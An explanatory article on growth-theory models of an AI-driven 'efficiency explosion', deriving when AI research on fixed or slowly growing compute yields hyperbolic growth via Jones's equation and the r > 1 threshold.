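# Whether an AI-driven efficiency explosion can produce hyperbolic growth when compute grows slowly

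## What do compute, efficiency and AI labour mean in growth models?

An efficiency explosion is a hypothetical period of self-reinforcing progress in AI software. AI systems do research that reduces the compute needed to run AI, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, who then find further efficiency improvements. The term comes from Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a theoretical paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It is narrower than the "intelligence explosion" of the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design still better machines. An efficiency explosion only requires the number of AIs to grow, even if no single AI becomes cleverer.

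Economists and AI forecasters study this process with equations from economic growth theory. Under some assumptions, a quantity in those equations goes to infinity at a finite date, even with no new chips.

### Compute, efficiency and AI labour

Compute (C) is the stock of computing hardware available to AI research, measured in operations per unit of time. Computational efficiency (A) is the amount of AI research work that one unit of compute yields, and it rises as software improves. AI labour (L) is the amount of research work that AI systems supply, measured in human-researcher equivalents. It is the product of compute and efficiency, L = C × A. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a post by the research institute Epoch AI, uses the same set-up and defines efficiency as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given number of operations produces.

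Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 AI workers, each as productive as one human researcher, and a software improvement halves the compute that each worker needs. The data centre can now run 2,000 workers. Compute (C) has not changed, but efficiency (A) has doubled, so AI labour (L) has doubled.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one company could run. It estimates that OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). It counts 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, because models produced about that many in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off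 by a factor of ten either way. This workforce is hypothetical, since the calculation assumes AI systems that match top human experts and cost no more to run than current ones. Any software change that halved the tokens needed for a day's research would double the count.

Epoch AI uses the related term "effective compute" for the computing resources available to AI development once software improvements are counted. If this year's software gets twice as much out of each operation as last year's, an unchanged cluster has twice the effective compute. Effective compute and AI labour are both hardware multiplied by software efficiency, but effective compute is measured in operations at an earlier year's software standard, and AI labour in researchers.

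"Efficiency" can mean inference efficiency, which is how little compute it takes to run an AI at a given level of ability, or training efficiency, which is how little it takes to produce one. Inference efficiency fits L = C × A directly, because when it improves, the same compute can run more workers. Better training efficiency gives a developer a more capable system from the same chips, so a modeller has to convert the extra ability into an equivalent number of researchers. Chan and colleagues assume this conversion is proportional and call the assumption potentially questionable.

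Counting workers also leaves out their quality. Chan and colleagues note that a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, a difference that a model cannot represent if it treats L as a single number. Ord sees the efficiency model as something of a lower bound because of this omission, since AI systems could also spend part of their effort on becoming more intelligent. Efficiency is attractive to model because people can measure it. Intelligence has no agreed scale, and the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another.

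### Growth below, at and above exponential

The simplest way to write a feedback loop is to let the speed of progress depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the increase in A per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p, the effective exponent, determines the kind of growth. (Ord writes this exponent as r, which usually denotes a different quantity in the literature.) Doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^p.

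At p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and A grows exponentially. At p = 0, the speed never changes and growth is linear. When p is between 0 and 1, progress gets faster in absolute terms, but the percentage growth rate falls. For example, at p = 1/2, A grows as the square of time. When forecasters ask whether AI progress will accelerate, they usually mean the percentage rate, which rises only if p is above 1, making growth hyperbolic.

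Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table compares doubling times across cases, assuming the first doubling takes two years in each.

| p | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | Time for all doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 2.8 years | 4 years | 45 years | infinite |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | infinite |
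| 1.1 | 2 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | about 30 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 1.4 years | 1 year | 32 days | 6.8 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 1.4 days | 4 years |

With p above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time. For p = 2, the doubling times in years are 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 4. A therefore passes every finite level before four years are up. Ord traces this series to a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In that model, AIs take over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the AIs' speed, which halves the time to the next doubling.

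Calculus gives the same answer for any p above 1. Rearranging the equation and integrating from the starting level A₀ yields

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) − (p − 1)kt

Because the exponent 1 − p is negative, the left side shrinks as A grows and would reach zero only if A were infinite. The right side falls at a steady rate and reaches zero at a date usually written t*. This date is t* = 1/((p − 1)g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. If growth starts at 25% a year, t* is four years away with p = 2 and forty years away with p = 1.1. Mathematicians call t* a singularity, which is the only sense of the word used here.

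Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential. In the family dA/dt = kA^p, all super-exponential growth is hyperbolic and has a singularity, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date, but this doesn't hold for super-exponential growth in general. Ord gives the counterexample dA/dt = A log A, where A grows as an exponential of an exponential but remains finite at every date. So evidence that growth rates are rising is not by itself evidence of a singularity.

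Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects anything to become infinite. He says the common view is that the model will stop matching reality at some point before t*. Exponential models can also stop matching reality. A population in a new habitat may grow almost exponentially for a long time, until crowding slows its growth and the population levels off. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research is limited because some problems have to be solved one after another and hardware can only operate so fast.

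A hyperbolic model can still be useful if it fails before t*. In the p = 2 row, ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand and finish 1.4 days before t*. If the model held until then, it would have correctly predicted a thousandfold gain, even if it failed afterwards. If it failed after the third doubling, the gain would be eightfold. We can't tell from the equation which of these will happen, because it leaves out the limits that would stop the process.

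### Jones's 1995 equation

So far p has been a free choice. To get a value for it, forecasters turn to a model of how research produces ideas, which the economist Charles Jones set out in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Earlier models, by Paul Romer and others, had made the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of researchers. On that view a country that doubles its research workforce should double its growth rate, and Jones argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this. In the notation now common in work on AI, his replacement is

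dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The model carries the name "semi-endogenous". Growth comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run rate depends on things outside the model.

A is the level of technology, which for AI software means computational efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ is each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ is the duplication parameter. Researchers working at the same time may pursue the same idea or spend time coordinating, so doubling their number need not double the rate of progress. With λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, whereas Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, allows any positive value.

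β, the idea-difficulty parameter, describes how quickly further percentage gains get harder as A rises. Dividing the equation by A shows its effect most clearly, because the growth rate is then δ L^λ A^(−β). If β = 1 and the workforce stays the same, a doubling of A halves the growth rate. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the standard illustration. Jones reports that chip density grew at a stable 35% a year for decades, but that by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s. He converts this into a β of about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole he gets about 3, on the assumption that λ = 1. Those numbers describe very different situations. With β below 1, past discoveries still help researchers to make larger absolute steps, only not in proportion to A. Above 1, even steps of a constant absolute size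 get harder. (Older papers, including Jones's own, often write the exponent of A as φ, which equals 1 − β.)

If the number of researchers is fixed, everything in front of A is constant and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 − β. Since β is positive, p is below 1 and A grows more slowly than exponentially. It grows roughly as time to the power 1/β, which is the fifth power of time if β is 0.2 and the cube root if β is 3. Progress never stops, but each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. A one-time increase in the number of researchers raises the growth rate for a while and leaves A permanently higher than it would have been, but the slowdown then resumes.

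Actual economies have nonetheless grown at a fairly steady rate for more than a century. In Jones's model, steady growth comes from a growing population. For the growth rate δ L^λ A^(−β) to stay constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, A grows at λn/β. With n at 2% a year, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, technology improves by 4% a year for as long as the population keeps growing. Jones (1998) notes in *Growth* that the model cannot sustain exponential growth without population growth.

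Jones thinks that, for humans, better researchers are unlikely to substitute for more researchers. Twenty years of schooling makes a person more productive than none, but only by a fixed amount. It doesn't make each generation more productive than the last at a constant percentage rate. The number of people can grow at such a rate because people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to how many of them there are.

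In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) cite as evidence for the theory that long-run economic growth has peaked at around 3% a year, close to the fastest sustained population growth, though they concede that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is scarce. The recent US record fits the theory less directly. By Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about 20% of US growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research, none of which can keep increasing forever.

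For most of human history, the number of researchers depended on technology. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who studied the last million years and found that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to population. Better technology fed more people, more people had more ideas, and Kremer's equations for this loop give hyperbolic growth. The loop weakened once societies stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI labour could bring it back, since L = C × A makes the number of researchers depend on technology again.

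### Why the models hold compute fixed

AI labour could also grow through C, and companies have bought a great deal of hardware in recent years. Forecasters set this aside because hardware takes longer to improve or expand than software. Developers can use improved software in research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues observe, while better or more plentiful hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on current chips, would take decades.

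Holding C constant is a good approximation when efficiency grows much faster than compute, for example if efficiency doubles every few months and the stock of chips every few years. Epoch AI regards the assumption as conservative, because any growth in compute would add to the research effort that efficiency supplies. But the assumption makes the existing evidence harder to apply. The available measurements of how AI software responds to research come from years when compute was growing fast, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to software in those years may have depended on the extra hardware.

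## How does the feedback loop produce hyperbolic growth when compute is fixed?

When AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, each improvement in A increases L, which affects how soon the next improvement arrives. Adding this dependence to Jones's equation takes two lines of algebra.

### Substituting AI labour into Jones's equation

Start with dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β) and replace L with C × A:

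dA/dt = δ (C × A)^λ A^(1−β)

Then collect the powers of A:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C are constant, this has the form dA/dt = kA^p, with k = δ C^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. With a fixed number of human researchers, p was 1 − β, which is always below 1. The feedback adds λ to the exponent, so p exceeds 1 and growth is hyperbolic exactly when λ exceeds β. Equivalently, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, must exceed 1.

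Suppose efficiency has just doubled. The same chips now run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the larger workforce more than makes up for the harder ideas, and the next doubling comes sooner.

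Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reach the same threshold without calculus. They imagine a single AI that writes one research paper a month on hardware that never changes. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the hardware can run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. If the second doubling takes six papers, three times as many as the first, the two AIs need three months. If the requirement triples again, the third doubling takes 4.5 months. Progress is slowing down, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle". If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the AIs finish in a month and a half. If the requirement keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings would take eight months in total.

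The dividing line between the fizzle and the explosion is where the number of papers needed per doubling itself doubles each time, because the workforce doubles too. In this example AIs never duplicate one another's work, so λ is 1 and the number of papers per doubling grows by a factor of 2^β each time. The fizzle therefore has a β of about 1.6 and an r of about 0.6, and the explosion has a β of about 0.6 and an r of about 1.7.

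Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This matches λ/β when effort grows exponentially, because A then grows λ/β times as fast as effort in Jones's equation. The definition also helps explain why the threshold is 1. One doubling of effort yields r doublings of efficiency, and because L = C × A, those provide r further doublings of effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort therefore leads to more than one further doubling.

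Ord limits λ to 1 or less, so hyperbolic growth requires a β below 1. Jones estimates β at about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the US economy. With λ = 1, those values would make r about 5 and about one third, but neither estimate is for AI software.

### Solving for the path of efficiency

The general solution of dA/dt = kA^p applies here with p − 1 = λ − β. If g₀ is the growth rate of efficiency at the start, the solution becomes

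(A/A₀)^(−(λ−β)) = 1 − (λ − β)g₀t

If λ is greater than β, the singularity comes at

t* = 1/((λ − β)g₀)

Solving for A gives

A = A₀ (1 − t/t*)^(−1/(λ−β))

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, obtain the same date in different notation.

Along this path the growth rate is g₀/(1 − t/t*), so it has doubled by t*/2 and quadrupled by 3t*/4, whatever the values of λ and β. Those values do affect how much efficiency, A, has grown by then. By t*/2 it has grown by a factor of 2^(1/(λ−β)), which is 32 if λ − β is 0.2 and only 2 if λ − β is 1.

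If λ = β, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially, as A = A₀e^(g₀t). Epoch AI sets this case aside because it requires two independent quantities to match exactly. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might still keep progress close to exponential by putting up barriers when AI improves uncomfortably fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

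If λ is less than β, the solution is

A = A₀ (1 + (β − λ)g₀t)^(1/(β−λ))

This is a power of time, as with a fixed human workforce, but the exponent is now 1/(β−λ) instead of 1/β.

In practice, software improves in separate steps, at times nobody can predict exactly. Li and colleagues check whether this changes the threshold. In their model, each new idea multiplies A by some factor, and ideas arrive at random at an average rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β and all ideas are the same size, the average wait shrinks by a constant factor from one idea to the next, so infinitely many waits add up to a finite time. They prove that A reaches infinity in finite time with probability 1 if r is above 1, and cannot do so if r is 1 or below. Randomness therefore leaves the threshold unchanged and only turns the single date t* into a range of possible dates. The proof doesn't cover setbacks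 that lower efficiency or ideas whose sizes depend on one another.

### What fixed compute does in the equation

Compute appears in the result only as the constant C^λ in front of A^p, so it affects the speed of growth but not p. Doubling the initial stock of chips, with the same software, multiplies g₀ by 2^λ and divides t* by the same number. If λ is 0.7, twice the compute divides the time to the singularity by about 1.6, and ten times the compute divides it by five.

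If r is below 1, no fixed amount of compute creates a singularity. A company with a thousand times more chips would make faster progress from the start, but its progress would slow down in the same way. If r is above 1, a smaller cluster only delays t*. This result applies to compute that runs AI researchers, and it could fail if research also needs compute for something else.

### How r and λ − β affect the outcome

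Growth accelerates when r is above 1, or equivalently when λ − β is above 0. The acceleration builds up at a pace that depends on λ − β, which equals β(r − 1), so two cases with the same r can accelerate at very different paces if β differs.

The table shows this for λ = 0.7 and three values of β. Efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it in six months if the rate stayed constant. The numbers are illustrative and were calculated from the formulas above, not taken from the papers.

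| β | r | λ − β | 2-fold gain | 32-fold | 1,024-fold | Million-fold | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 5.6 months | 1.8 years | 2.7 years | 3.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years | none |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | −0.2 | 6.4 months | 3.6 years | 10.8 years | 54 years | none |

The first doubling takes about six months in every row, so timing it to the nearest month would not show whether growth will accelerate toward a singularity or fizzle out. By the time efficiency has grown 1,024-fold, the growth rate has quadrupled with β = 0.5 and fallen to a quarter of its starting value with β = 0.9.

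If r stays at 1.4 but both parameters are ten times smaller, so that λ = 0.07 and β = 0.05, growth still accelerates toward a singularity, but the singularity is 36 years away instead of 3.6. The 1,024-fold gain takes 4.7 years, barely less than the five years of the exponential case. Even an exact estimate of r is therefore not enough on its own to predict a date.

Here, "doubles in six months" describes the growth rate at the start. If growth is accelerating, the first doubling takes slightly less than six months. If the first doubling actually took six months, the singularity in the top row would come at 3.9 years rather than 3.6. Li and colleagues calculate both versions for λ − β = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The singularity comes at 16.65 months if the 4.5 months describes the starting rate, and at 19 months if it describes the actual first doubling.

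Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency every six months. This is the midpoint between about eight months for training and about four months for running a model, and they call the uncertainty substantial. They guess that a large automated workforce might shorten the doubling time to a month or two as soon as it starts work. Every time in the table is proportional to the initial doubling time, so if that were one month, the singularity in the top row would be about seven months away.

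A fast start can also produce a large gain without any acceleration. Eth and Davidson calculate a case with r = 0.7, λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still grows about 30-fold in a little under a year. So if r is below 1, there is no singularity in this model, but progress after automation could still be large.

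### What L = C × A assumes

The algebra is simple and nobody disputes it. Most of the disagreement is about the substitution L = C × A, which depends on several assumptions about how research works.

The model counts only AI labour. Ord notes this in a footnote and adds that a modeller could include both human and AI researchers, with the AI share rising as AI becomes more efficient. But if some tasks still required people, adding AI researchers would not make up for a shortage of human ones.

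It also assumes that twice as many AIs provide twice the research labour. Duplicated work doesn't violate this assumption, because λ accounts for it separately. However, estimates of λ are based on human researchers, and copies of one model may well duplicate more work because they share the same training. But a developer could use an efficiency gain to run each copy faster instead of running more copies. A team that works at twice the speed has no more duplication than before, so λ should then be closer to 1.

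Each copy may do much less research than one human researcher. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that early systems will need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million AIs would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. This would make the initial growth rate much lower. But if each copy does a fixed fraction of a researcher's work, the exponent stays the same, because the fraction only changes the constant that includes C^λ.

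A more serious problem arises if A does not measure inference efficiency, the efficiency of running AI. L = C × A is true almost by definition for inference efficiency, but much of the available data measures something else. Epoch AI notes that its computer vision data measures training efficiency and its reinforcement learning data measures how much experience a system needs to learn, and that neither exactly matches the model. Suppose L is instead proportional to A^s, where A is the measured efficiency. The substitution then gives p = 1 + sλ − β, and hyperbolic growth requires r to be above 1/s. If doubling training efficiency raised effective AI labour by only 41%, s would be one half and r would have to exceed 2.

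Chan and colleagues assume a proportional conversion for training efficiency, which amounts to s = 1, though they allow that the true value could be higher. Eth and Davidson avoid the issue by counting an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubled efficiency would. This definition makes s equal to 1, but using it requires measuring cognitive output.

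Finally, the model assumes that thinking is the only input to research. Epoch AI calls this assumption critical, because AI researchers also run experiments, which use compute. If software progress doesn't greatly reduce the compute these experiments need, the model overstates the case for a singularity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives different conditions for a singularity when compute is a second input to research.

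The growth equation also assumes that λ and β stay constant as A rises and that every improvement takes effect immediately.

### Adding a fixed number of human researchers

Not every departure from these assumptions affects the threshold. Suppose a human team of constant size H keeps working alongside the AIs, and that an hour of human work and an hour of equivalent AI work are interchangeable. Total labour is then C × A + H, and the equation becomes

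dA/dt = δ (C × A + H)^λ A^(1−β)

If λ exceeds β, progress at every level of A is at least as fast with human labour as without it, so the singularity still happens and comes no later. If λ is at most β, adding human labour cannot create a singularity. Once AI labour has overtaken H, total labour is less than twice the AI labour, so progress is less than 2^λ times as fast as with AI alone. Like extra compute, human labour then speeds up progress by no more than a constant factor.

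Ord's general test for a singularity gives the same answer. It adds up the time that each small gain in A takes, from A₀ to infinity, and there is a singularity if the total is finite. Whether it is finite depends on how fast A grows when A is very large, where the human contribution is negligible.

The human team affects the early part of the path, because the growth rate is now δ (C × A + H)^λ A^(−β). Differentiating this shows that the growth rate rises only when the AI share of total labour exceeds β/λ, or 1/r. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, that threshold is 71%. If the human team is as large as the AI workforce at the start, efficiency initially grows 1.6 times as fast as it would with the AIs alone. The growth rate then falls by about 6% until A has risen 2.5-fold, and rises without limit after that. The human team brings the singularity forward only from 3.6 years to 3.3. A falling growth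 rate in a mixed workforce doesn't prove that λ is below β, because AI may not be doing enough of the work yet.

### The argument since 2024

The argument took its present form in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which surveyed methods for estimating Jones's equation from data. In an appendix, Erdil and colleagues explain why r matters so much, using an economy that reinvests part of its output in capital and uses that capital for research. This economy grows hyperbolically when r + α is above 1, where α is the exponent of capital in production. They stress that the outcome depends on r and not on λ or β separately. When software runs on fixed hardware, capital doesn't accumulate, so r alone has to exceed 1 for growth to be hyperbolic.

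Epoch AI's post about the survey then made the substitution for AI by setting research effort equal to compute times efficiency, and stated the threshold of r = 1. It credited the researcher Tom Davidson with naming this scenario the "software singularity". As Ord acknowledges, the basic idea is older. Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's Law.

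In March 2025, Eth and Davidson used the condition to make a forecast. They asked what would happen after AI could do every task in AI research, and they widened the definition of A to include improvements in ability as well as cost. In an August 2026 paper, Ord writes out the substitution in full and shows that it restores a singularity even in Jones's relatively tame model. He spends most of the paper on reasons why the singularity might not occur under more realistic assumptions. A month later, Chan and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, used the same equation in a paper for policymakers.

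This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. All of these papers start from Jones's equation and add AI labour to it in the same way, so they were bound to find the same threshold. The groups also overlap, since Davidson and Eth co-authored the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Ord thanks Davidson for discussions. The equation has hardly changed since 2024, and whether it describes AI research is a separate question.

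Ord says that "labour explosion" would be an even more precise name than "efficiency explosion", because the amount of research work grows explosively, not the intelligence of any one AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises the related concern that the standard models, including Eth and Davidson's, measure research in units of efficiency and so ignore the difference between more efficient AI and more capable AI.

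Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound because an extra option, here making AI more intelligent, cannot make the best available outcome worse. But this argument applies only if the model's other assumptions hold. If research also requires large experiments or tasks that AI cannot do, real progress could be slower than the supposed lower bound. Ord adds that even with a useful lower bound, the important work of modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains to be done.

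## What changes if compute grows slowly instead of staying fixed?

Companies add AI chips every quarter, so compute isn't fixed. It can grow on a schedule determined by factory capacity and by budgets that companies set years earlier. It can also grow in response to AI progress, if AI helps to design better chips or earns the money to buy more of them. Growth on an independent schedule changes the date of a singularity, but only growth that responds to AI progress can also change whether one happens.

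### Compute that grows at a constant rate

Suppose compute grows at a constant rate g, so that C = C₀e^(gt). The derivation below does not come from any of the papers, but it needs only Jones's equation with L = C × A substituted in. Write G for the growth rate of efficiency, which is δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

(dG/dt)/G = λg + (λ − β)G

The term λg is the contribution from new chips, which is a positive constant. The term (λ − β)G is the software feedback, which is positive if λ > β and negative if λ < β.

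The full solution is the fixed-compute solution with t replaced by

τ = (e^(λgt) − 1)/(λg)

Here τ is the time that a fixed stock of chips would need to reach the same efficiency. With λ = 0.7 and compute growing 30% a year (g = ln 1.3, or about 0.26), one year of growing compute brings as much progress as 1.1 years of fixed compute, and five years bring as much as 8.2 years of fixed compute.

If λ exceeds β, the singularity comes when τ reaches the fixed-compute date t*, which happens at

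t = ln(1 + λgt*)/(λg)

This date is always earlier than t*, the date with fixed compute. For example, if β = 0.5 and efficiency starts growing at a rate that would double it in six months, the date is 3.6 years away with fixed compute and 2.8 years away if compute grows 30% a year.

If λ = β, the feedback term vanishes and only the push from new chips remains. The growth rate is then g₀e^(λgt), which rises by 20% a year in this example, and efficiency follows

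A = A₀ exp(g₀(e^(λgt) − 1)/(λg))

This is doubly exponential growth, as in Ord's example dA/dt = A log A, so there is no singularity.

If λ is less than β, the two terms have opposite signs, and the growth rate settles where they cancel, at λg/(β − λ). With β = 0.9 this is 0.92, so efficiency eventually multiplies by 2.5 each year. Growth starts at fourfold a year and settles slowly, and is still 2.9-fold a year after five years. With fixed compute, growth would have slowed to 1.8-fold a year by then and would keep slowing towards zero. The feedback still contributes a lot. If a human workforce grew at 30% a year with the same λ and β, Jones's formula λn/β would give efficiency growth of only 23% a year.

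The table gives the times in years for compute growing 30% a year, with the fixed-compute times in brackets.

| β | r | 32-fold gain | 1,024-fold | Million-fold | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 (1.8) | 2.2 (2.7) | 2.6 (3.4) | 2.8 (3.6) |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2.1 (2.5) | 3.5 (5) | 5.7 (10) | none |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 2.8 (3.6) | 6 (10.8) | 13 (54) | none |

New chips make the most difference when software progress would slow down without them. With β = 0.9, they bring the million-fold gain forward by about four decades. With β = 0.5, they bring it forward by less than a year, because software feedback soon produces nearly all of the growth.

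Slow compute growth therefore cannot remove a singularity that the fixed-compute model has. As long as compute does not shrink, τ increases at least as fast as calendar time, so it must reach t*. Steady outside growth in compute also cannot create a singularity. If the fixed-compute model has none, efficiency is finite at every finite τ, and τ is finite at every finite date. The same argument holds for any schedule of chip purchases, however steep, unless compute itself becomes infinite at a finite date.

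If compute instead shrank by a constant percentage each year, because chips wore out or governments confiscated them, τ would level off and might never reach t*. In the example with β = 0.5, compute would have to fall by about a third every year to prevent the singularity.

When compute grows much more slowly than efficiency, we can hold C constant to determine whether a singularity exists, but not always to estimate its date. The size of the correction to the date depends on λgt*, which equals λg divided by (λ − β)g₀. The fixed-compute date is therefore accurate only if compute grows slowly relative to the feedback, which is weak when λ and β are close. In the example, efficiency initially grows about five times as fast as compute, but compute growth still shortens the time to the singularity by almost a quarter. If β were 0.68 instead of 0.5, the singularity would be 36 years away with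 fixed compute and 11 years away with compute growing 30% a year.

### How fast AI compute is growing

The 30% growth in these examples is far below the current rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but by Epoch AI's estimate it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Some of its data suggest a further slowdown, though this is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate, because older chips will make up a shrinking share of it.

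The capacity to run AI agents may be growing faster than raw compute, which counts only arithmetic operations. That capacity also depends on chips' memory and their links to other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If that continued, a model of automated research would have to use the higher figure.

A company's research depends on its own compute rather than the world total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole, which is possible because others still hold most AI chips. According to the same article, the top labs may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on total production. A lab could also raise C quickly by moving chips from serving customers to research,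 but only until all its chips were used for research.

Forecasters disagree about when and how far growth will slow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, expected the world's stock of compute to grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027, with 1.35-fold coming from better chips and 1.65-fold from making more of them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on that work and expects annual growth to fall from about 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of supply bottlenecks around extreme ultraviolet lithography. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers it feasible for the exponential trends in compute, investment and energy to continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most credible causes of a slowdown.

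Money could also limit compute growth. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, divides past growth into two parts: compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and investment about 2.5-fold. Investment is unlikely to keep up that pace. The baseline in Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026) has annual AI capital spending rising from $765 billion in 2026 to $1,636 billion in 2031, with growth slowing from 32% in 2027 to 4% in the final year. These figures rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong. But even with flat spending, each year's budget would buy about 1.5 times as much compute as the last if hardware kept improving at its historical rate. For compute to grow as slowly as 1.25-fold a year, hardware progress would therefore have to slow too, or chip factories would have to fall behind demand.

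The next table shows the model's results for these rates, again with λ = 0.7 and efficiency initially growing fourfold a year. The results assume that each rate lasts indefinitely, though none of the forecasters expects the higher ones to.

| Yearly growth of compute | Basis | Singularity if β = 0.5 | Eventual yearly growth of efficiency if β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | fixed-compute model | 3.6 years | falls towards zero |
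| 1.25-fold | Europe 2031, for 2031 | 2.9 years | 2.2-fold |
| 2.2-fold | Europe 2031, for today | 2 years | 16-fold |
| 2.5-fold | Epoch AI, new capacity since 2024 | 1.9 years | 25-fold |
| 3.3-fold | Epoch AI, total capacity since 2022 | 1.7 years | 65-fold |

In the last column r is only 0.78, so efficiency growth would slow if compute stayed fixed. Yet if compute kept growing at close to today's pace, efficiency growth would accelerate for years, from fourfold a year towards 16-fold or more. With these parameters, efficiency growth accelerates from the start only if compute grows by more than 49% a year, which is between today's rate and the forecast for 2031. Faster efficiency growth during a chip boom is therefore weak evidence that r exceeds 1. Efficiency growth after the boom would be a better test. If compute growth then dropped to 1.25-fold a year, efficiency growth would fall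 back towards 2.2-fold with β = 0.9 but keep rising with β = 0.5.

### Compute that responds to AI progress

So far the growth of compute has had nothing to do with what the AIs achieve. Suppose instead that each doubling of AI labour eventually leads to h doublings of compute. It also leads to r doublings of efficiency, as before. Because L = C × A, the two gains add up, and one doubling of AI labour leads to r + h further doublings. The condition for a singularity changes from r > 1 to

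r + h > 1

When β = 0.9, r is 0.78, so software alone would not produce a singularity. Growing compute could produce one if h were at least 0.22, meaning that each doubling of AI labour raised compute by about 17%.

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by the research group Forethought, distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. AI can improve software, improve chip technology, or help produce more chips. Forethought puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than the output of a model. Their order makes sense given Jones's estimates, in which r is about 5 for computer chips, far above the threshold.

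With returns that high, AI can matter even if it does little of the chip research. Suppose that doubling AI labour raises the effective research labour in chip design by only 3.5%, because people still do most of the work. That is an exponent of 0.05, so h is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, just enough to put the β = 0.9 case over the threshold. But the margin is so small that, if chips start out improving at Jones's 35% a year, the singularity would be well over a century away.

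*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a more general case, a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector can help the others. This creates a technological feedback loop. For instance, better software supplies more AI researchers for chip design, and better chips then run more AIs to work on software. There is also an economic feedback loop, because higher output finances further research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two loops overcomes diminishing returns. The condition r + h > 1 is a simplified version in which h combines everything outside software.

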